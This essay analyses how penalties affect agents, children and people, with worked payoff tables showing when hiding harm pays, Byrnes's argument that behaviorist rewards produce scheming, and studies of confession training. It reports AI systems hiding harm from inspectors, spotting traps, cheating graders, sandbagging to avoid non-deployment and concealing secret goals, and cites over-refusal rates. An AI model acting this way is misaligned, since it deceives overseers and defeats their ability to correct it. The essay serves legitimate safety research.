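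Models refuse far fewer harmless requests when the requests are less deliberately confusing. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic reports that, in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious hacking requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more harmless ones. It describes Claude Opus 5 as combining a high rate of harmless responses with one of the lowest rates of unnecessary refusal among recent models. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic deliberately set the separate filters that guard against hacking to block some harmless uses, because the model is more capable at hacking.

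### Gradual and sudden punishment

How a penalty begins can matter as much as how long it lasts. In 1960, Neal Miller reported that rats kept running towards food through a strong electric shock if he had started with weak shocks and raised them gradually. Rats that received the strong shock suddenly were much more likely to stop. Nathan Azrin and William Holz reached the same conclusion in their 1966 review of research on punishment, and advised introducing punishment at full strength to suppress a behaviour.

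Suppose a harmful action gives a reward of 3 before any penalty and a safe action gives 1. An ordinary value learner gives up the harmful action once the penalty exceeds 2, whether the penalty rises suddenly or gradually. A learner with a fading penalty can respond differently in the two cases. Suppose it counts only the part of the penalty above the level it is used to, which starts at zero and moves halfway to the latest penalty after each harmful act. If the penalty starts at 5, the agent counts all of it, the harmful action nets −2, and the agent stops. If the penalty starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.5 with each act, the counted part never exceeds 1, so the agent still prefers the harmful action when the penalty reaches 5 on the tenth act.

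The rats may have got used to the shock in this way, or they may have kept running because they learned that food followed the pain. A sudden strong shock prevents both, because the rat stops running before it can get used to the shocks or learn that food follows them.

Penalties for artificial agents often start low and rise during training. A constrained learner's multiplier usually follows this pattern, and Lipton and colleagues raised the strength of intrinsic fear from zero because this made training more stable. The animal results aren't evidence against this practice as long as the agent counts each penalty in full, but they do suggest a way to check whether a penalty's effect is fading unnoticed. A designer could train one group of agents with a slowly rising penalty and another with the full penalty from the start, then compare how often each group does harm at the same final penalty.

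### Keeping the penalty or keeping the memory

A persistent penalty and a persistent memory protect against different failures.

| Situation | Full penalty for every harmful act | Lasting memory of past harm |
|---|---|---|
| The agent still does harm | Keeps harm unattractive | Adds caution before the next act |
| The agent has stopped doing harm | Has no further effect | Keeps the agent careful |
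| A network learns a new task | Restores caution only after new harm | Can prevent the forgetting |
| The danger has gone | Lets the agent learn this if it tries again | Can discourage it from trying |

The first column describes an ordinary reward with no fading, which is easy to keep. The second describes a memory of past violations, which is harder to design. If a constrained learner's multiplier falls during safe periods, the learner loses part of that memory, even though it would still count any new violation in full. But if the memory never changes, a single false alarm can permanently rule out a useful action.

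One way to limit both faults is to let evidence, but not time or reward, weaken the memory. The warehouse robot would keep its record of collisions through months of safe work, however much reward it could get by moving faster. If the company later put a barrier between the robot and the workers, engineers could add safe examples from a simulator or supervised trials to show that the old danger had gone. The 248 matched requests had a similar effect on language models, but they also led the models to give some harmful answers. Engineers would therefore need to check that new examples reduce the excessive caution without bringing back the original danger.

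## Whether lasting penalties encourage hiding

Agents usually receive penalties only for harm that somebody detects, so an agent can avoid a penalty by giving up the harmful action or by making it harder to detect. A designer who makes penalties last might end up with agents that behave well only where someone can see them.

### What an agent gains by hiding

In the running example, the harmful action gains 3 and draws a penalty of 5, while the safe action pays 1. Suppose inspectors detect open harm 80% of the time. For a cost of 0.5, the agent can conceal the harm and cut that chance to 10%. On average,

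open harm = 3 − 0.8 × 5 = −1

hidden harm = 3 − 0.5 − 0.1 × 5 = 2

The agent does best by causing harm and hiding it. With no penalty, it would have caused the same harm openly, since hiding it would only have lowered its reward by 0.5. The table shows what happens at other penalties.

| Penalty | Open harm | Hidden harm | Safe action | Best choice | Gain from hiding instead of acting openly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
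| 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | Open harm | −0.5 |
| 5 | −1 | 2 | 1 | Hidden harm | 3 |
| 10 | −5 | 1.5 | 1 | Hidden harm | 6.5 |
| 20 | −13 | 0.5 | 1 | Safe action | 13.5 |

Hidden harm is the best choice at any penalty between about 0.71 and 15. A penalty of 20 deters hidden harm, but the gain from hiding grows from 3 to 13.5.

That gain makes no difference while the agent chooses the safe action, but it matters after an accident, when the safe action is no longer available. After damaging a shelf by mistake, the warehouse robot can expect to lose 16 if it leaves the damage in view and 2.5 if it hides the damage. The penalty that stops the robot from doing deliberate harm therefore also gives it a strong reason to cover up its mistakes.

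Better detection doesn't have this drawback. If the penalty stays at 5 but inspectors find more than 30% of hidden harm, the safe action becomes the best choice, and the gain from hiding falls from 3 to 2 or less. The same happens if concealment lowers the agent's payoff by more than 1.5.

### Whether persistence is to blame

An agent can have a reason to hide harm even when the penalty no longer surprises it, because it still stores a value of −1 for open harm and 2 for hidden harm. Similarly, a driver who expects a parking ticket on a certain corner has a reason to look for a street without wardens.

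A fading penalty eventually removes the motive to hide, but only by removing the deterrent as well. Suppose the penalty starts at 5 and the agent counts it half as much after each time it is caught. After the third time, the penalty counts as only 0.625, so hiding is no longer worth the effort and the agent starts doing harm openly. Since inspectors catch hidden harm one time in ten, this takes 30 hidden acts on average. An observer would think the agent had suddenly become harmful, although it had been doing harm all along.

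A fading penalty can also lead an agent to start hiding harm. An agent that faces a penalty of 20 chooses the safe action. If inspectors catch it after one accident and it then counts the penalty as only 10, hidden harm becomes its best choice, with a value of 1.5.

Exaggerated penalties can also make an agent overvalue hiding. Under the accumulating rule, an agent might come to treat getting caught as a loss of 50 when the real penalty is 5. It would then value cutting the chance of detection from 80% to 10% at 35, when the reduction is really worth 3.5.

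Memory can also make the hiding last longer than the penalty. If the designer abolishes the penalty, open harm is worth 3 and hidden harm 2.5, but the agent's stored value for open harm stays at −1 until it acts openly. For the same reason, an employee whose manager once punished an honest report may keep quiet for years under a new manager.

A penalty's persistence can strengthen the motive to hide, or keep the habit of hiding going after the reason for it has gone, but it doesn't create the motive. A penalty that starts high and then fades can also lead to hiding.

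### Punishment and lying

Children at a harsh school seem to lie more about breaking rules. The University of Toronto's *Harsh discipline fosters dishonesty in young children* (2011) describes a study by Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee of three- and four-year-olds at two West African schools in the same neighbourhood. Teachers at one school routinely beat or slapped pupils, even for small offences such as forgetting a pencil, while those at the other used scoldings and time-outs.

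The researchers told each of 84 children not to peek at a toy, then left the child alone with it. Most children at both schools peeked. When an adult asked about it, nearly all the peekers from the punitive school lied, compared with just over half of those from the other school. The children from the punitive school also told more convincing lies.

These results resemble the table's row for a penalty of 5, where the agent still does the forbidden thing but has more reason to hide it. Beatings were routine at the punitive school, so the children had presumably come to expect them, and they still lied to avoid punishment. But the researchers didn't assign children to schools, and families who choose a harsh school may also be stricter at home.

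A later experiment in Canada tested more directly why children tell the truth. According to McGill University's *Punishing kids for lying just doesn't work* (2014), Talwar's team left each child alone for one minute with a toy on a table behind them, and a hidden camera showed that 251 of them (67.5%) peeked. Children were more likely to tell the truth to please an adult, or because they thought it was right, than when they feared punishment.

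Children lie for reasons other than fear of punishment. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* (Prodan, Moldovan and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which 196 children aged 9 to 11 played a trivia game that gave them a chance to cheat. Children with rejecting parents were more likely to cheat and lie, as were children who better understood that people can interpret the same thing differently. Skill at predicting what someone else will believe probably makes concealment easier, for artificial agents as well as children.

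### When a fine replaces guilt

A penalty can also weaken a person's other reasons for behaving well. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) describes a study of ten Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks, then introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child at six of the centres for twelve weeks. Lateness at those six centres roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the researchers removed the fine.

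*Is a Fine Still a Price?*, a later project that turned the experiment into survey questions, summarises the usual explanation. Parents had felt they ought to be on time, and the fine turned the teacher's extra time into something they could buy. Suppose being late is worth 3 to a parent and being punctual is worth 1. Guilt takes 4 off the value of being late, leaving −1. If a fine of 1 replaces the guilt, being late is worth 2. If the centre later drops the fine but the guilt doesn't return, being late is worth 3.

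Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation based on what parents learned from the fine. Before it was introduced, parents didn't know what would happen if they were often late, and they may have feared something worse than paying 10 shekels. Afterward, they knew how little being late would cost. If so, the penalty deterred them less because it became predictable, even though they still counted the full 10 shekels as a cost.

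Parents couldn't hide their lateness, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about concealment. But a person can feel guilty about something nobody else knows, while a fine applies only if someone finds out. If a fine replaced guilt where people could hide what they did, those who hid it would face no penalty.

### Immunity for people who report mistakes

Aviation regulators have tried to get people to report their own mistakes by promising not to punish them. Since the 1970s, American pilots who unintentionally break a rule have usually been able to avoid a fine by reporting it within ten days to a system run by NASA. Denmark went further in 2001 with a law that protected aviation staff from punishment if they reported an incident within 72 hours. The protection didn't cover accidents, sabotage, or negligence caused by alcohol or drugs.

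Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports a year before the new law and more than 900 in its first year. Incidents are very unlikely to have become 60 times as common, so most of the increase must have come from incidents that controllers would not have reported before. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so immunity may not explain the whole increase.

Full immunity would be a poor rule for deliberate harm. If the agent in the running example could avoid the penalty just by reporting what it had done, reported harm would be worth 3, and the agent would choose it every time.

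### A smaller penalty for owning up

A lower penalty for people who report themselves can encourage honesty without giving up deterrence. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out how large the discount should be. In its basic model, people decide whether to commit a harmful act. The authority examines each person with probability p, and anyone it catches pays a penalty s. Someone who reports the act pays r instead and avoids examination.

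An offender who keeps quiet expects to pay p × s, so offenders will report themselves if

r ≤ p × s

If the authority sets r equal to p × s, the average penalty for committing the act stays the same, so the same people commit it, but now they all report it.

The authority also saves money. Suppose it examines 10% of 1,000 firms, and 300 of them have broken a rule. Without self-reporting, it carries out 100 examinations and catches about 30 offenders. If all 300 offenders report themselves, it needs only 70 examinations to check 10% of the rest. People who dislike risk are also better off, because they pay a small penalty for certain instead of facing a small chance of a large one.

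The offenders in this model can't change their chance of getting caught. If they can, a report has to compete with concealment, so the reporting penalty can't be higher than

cost of hiding + chance of detection when hidden × full penalty

With the payoffs in the running example and a full penalty of 5, this limit is 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 1. A penalty of 1 for reported harm still leaves the agent with 2, more than it gets from the safe action, so the discount leads the agent to report the harm but not to avoid it.

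If the full penalty is 20, the limit rises to 2.5. The reporting penalty must also be more than 2 to make reported harm worth less than the safe action. A reporting penalty of 2.25 meets both conditions.

| Choice | Value with a full penalty of 20 |
|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 |
| Harm, then a report | 0.75 |
| Hidden harm | 0.5 |
| Open harm without a report | −13 |

The agent chooses the safe action. If it causes harm by accident, its expected loss is 2.25 if it reports the harm and 2.5 if it hides it, so it reports. The discount removes the main drawback of a large penalty, but the margin is narrow. If the agent found a way to cut the chance of detection from 10% to 5%, its expected loss from hiding would fall to 1.5 and it would stop reporting.

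The discount also depends on the full penalty not fading. If an agent came to count the full penalty of 20 as 5, it would expect to lose only 1 by hiding an accident, so it would no longer accept a loss of 2.25 to report it. If both penalties faded in proportion, the agent would still prefer reporting to hiding, but it would also begin to cause harm on purpose.

### Penalties for getting caught

A discount can't help when the agent is certain that nobody will find out, because it then expects no penalty. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that this is a basic problem with most rewards used to train AI. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. He expects such rewards to eventually produce AI systems that scheme, meaning they act cooperatively while looking for chances to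 do something very harmful.

Byrnes starts from the fact that an agent learns a rule by sometimes breaking it, and no overseer catches every violation. If an agent steals ten times and gets caught eight times, the idea that stealing brings a penalty fits eight cases, while the idea that getting caught stealing brings a penalty fits all ten. Byrnes thinks training will gradually favour the second idea.

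Byrnes doubts that an agent would learn the first idea just because it is simpler, since existing programs already learn exceptions that help them predict reward. For example, they learn that the ghosts in *Pac-Man* are dangerous except when they turn blue.

Designers could also set traps, giving the agent what looks like a safe opportunity to misbehave and penalising it if it does. Byrnes compares such an agent to a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been harshly punished each time. If a riot later leaves the guards dead and the gates open, nobody would expect him to stay in his cell. He learned that those attempts would fail, but he still wants to leave. Byrnes recommends traps as a way to check an agent, but not as the main way to make it safe.

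In the running example, traps would fail if the agent could recognise them. With a penalty of 20, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter hidden harm if the agent can't tell when it will get caught. But if it can recognise the one occasion in ten that is a trap, it behaves well on that occasion, and hidden harm is worth 2.5 on the other nine. A larger or more persistent penalty makes no difference, because the agent never receives it.

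Byrnes is mainly concerned with future AI that learns roughly as the human brain does. He doesn't think today's language models fit this description well, because they get most of their abilities from imitating text rather than from rewards. But he says the argument would apply to language models that learned mostly from rewards, and he points out that models trained heavily on tasks with checkable answers have often lied and cheated. More generally, penalising the misbehaviour a monitor detects can teach AI models to misbehave less visibly.

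### Replies to Byrnes

One reader objected in the comments on Byrnes's post that overseers only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them, and that AI assistants could help them keep up as the agent improves. The arithmetic supports this for behaviour. With a penalty of 20, overseers need to catch only 7.5% of hidden harm, as long as the agent can't predict which cases they will catch.

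Byrnes answered that his claim was about what the agent would want to do if it were sure of getting away with it. He compared the agent to a small child who loves climbing and says he would like to go to outer space. Adults can easily keep the child out of a rocket, but stopping him from wanting to go is much harder. This is a large concession, since a designer might accept an agent with bad wishes if it never got the chance to act on them. Whether that is safe depends on how well the agent recognises a real chance.

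The same reader pointed out that training rewards an agent for what happens within a limited time, so secretly gaining power would be reinforced only if it led to reward within that time. Byrnes replied that people make plans far longer than anything they have experienced, citing his ten-year-old son's 30-year career plan. Another reader expected training to cover longer periods anyway, because many valuable tasks take months or years.

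Another objection is that Byrnes's argument would also apply to a reward that depended on the agent's thoughts as well as its actions, since the agent could still learn to produce whatever thoughts looked sincere. Byrnes partly agreed, and had already noted that curiosity, which depends on what the agent knows as well as what it does, makes the problem worse.

### A penalty that applies in secret

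Byrnes thinks human compassion shows that a penalty can work when nobody is watching. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025), he imagines an all-powerful being who offers to give his wife a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a planet of peaceful aliens. He wouldn't press it, even though nobody would ever know, because the thought of the aliens suffering is unpleasant in itself.

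For the agent in the running example, this would mean a penalty of 5 for every harmful act it knows it has done, whether or not inspectors find out. Open harm would be worth −2 and hidden harm −2.5, so hiding would lower the agent's payoff by 0.5 and bring no benefit.

An ordinary learner would have trouble keeping such a penalty. *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) explains why with the example of a large spider. The brain can detect a spider in view, but it has no direct way to detect one that has crawled out of sight. If fear depended only on seeing the spider, a person could feel better by closing their eyes, and would eventually learn to treat unseen spiders as harmless. Undetected harm poses the same problem because no outside penalty confirms the agent's expectation.

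Byrnes proposes that the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings only when people are present. At other times it uses what it learned without revising it, so people don't unlearn compassion when they are alone. If he is right, an agent would hide less when its internal penalty for harm persists and it does not treat the absence of punishment as evidence that the harm was acceptable.

This explanation is a hypothesis about the brain. People's lies grew in Garrett's experiment, which suggests that their internal penalties may not always last. Byrnes also warns that an agent that stops revising what it has learned may misjudge situations unlike any it learned from. A robot that learned about injuries from people in overalls might not recognise an injury to somebody in a wheelchair.

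### Rewarding honest admission

Developers can also keep the penalty unchanged and separately reward the agent for reporting truthfully what it did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of this. After answering a user, the model is prompted for a "confession", in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A second model scores the confession only for honesty. This score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model loses no reward by admitting that it cheated.

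OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of its answers. The share of violations it failed to admit must have been higher, because the 4.4% is a share of all answers, including those that broke no instruction. If half the answers broke one, for example, the model failed to admit 8.8% of its violations. Most of these failures to admit a violation seem to have been honest mistakes, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had done anything wrong.

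In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare confessions to an anonymous tip line where a wrongdoer can turn himself in, collect the reward and keep what he gained from the crime. They expect honest confessions to earn more reward because admitting to cheating is usually easier than lying about it convincingly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the program that grades it, so cheating has the higher expected reward. If a lie in the confession would also succeed half the time, the model does better to confess whenever the judge would accept an honest account more than half the time. The judge usually would, because the model can show exactly how it cheated.

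An experiment with a weak judge supports this. The model had to write sentences of particular lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words, and the judge increasingly accepted these answers. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure.

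By the same calculation, the method would stop working if a judge missed 99% of lies about some subtle kind of misconduct and misunderstood 5% of honest admissions, because the model would then do better by lying. The weak-judge experiment didn't test this case, because anyone can check a sentence's length once the model has pointed out the problem.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to say plainly that it had broken an instruction, where before it had often said only that it was unsure. That could mean it became more honest, or just more thorough. Confessions seemed to get worse in one test, which gave models a reason to answer badly on purpose by telling them that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed. After training, the model often admitted giving wrong answers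 but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested admissions under stronger pressure. They trained GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions, each shown once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. They asked the model after each answer whether it was true, and the model learned to reply honestly. They then gave the model longer tasks with a secret goal, such as booking only one airline's flights even though they cost far more, and told it to keep the goal confidential.

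When asked afterwards whether it had a hidden goal, the original model always denied it. The retrained version nearly always admitted it, and falsely claimed to have one at most 1% of the time. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the retrained model scored 0.98 and the original scored 0. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the secret goal's details from the retrained model, depending on the task, and none from the original.

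Admitting to small factual errors therefore made the model more likely to admit to something quite different, its secret goals. But it had received those goals as instructions and had never faced a penalty for revealing them. It also answered less reliably when asked whether it had done anything harmful. Li and colleagues suspect that earlier training had made it less likely to describe itself as harmful or unsafe. If so, penalties meant to make the model harmless had also made it less likely to admit harm.

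The method also has a drawback. Half the answers in the training data are wrong, and in a 2026 follow-up, *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, Chaurasia, Tan and Li report that the model makes more mistakes on questions like the ones it trained on.

Neither method reduces the misbehaviour itself. Li and colleagues' model pursued its secret goals about as successfully as before, and OpenAI says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. Developers will therefore be tempted to penalise what a model admits. In the running example, an agent that has hidden its harm expects to lose 0.5 if it keeps quiet and 5 if it confesses and gets the full penalty. If a lie earned nothing, the reward for honesty would have to exceed 4.5 to make confessing worthwhile, or 18 if the penalty were 20. Developers can avoid this problem by leaving the reward for the confessed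 act unchanged and using confessions to find faults in the training tasks or improve monitoring.
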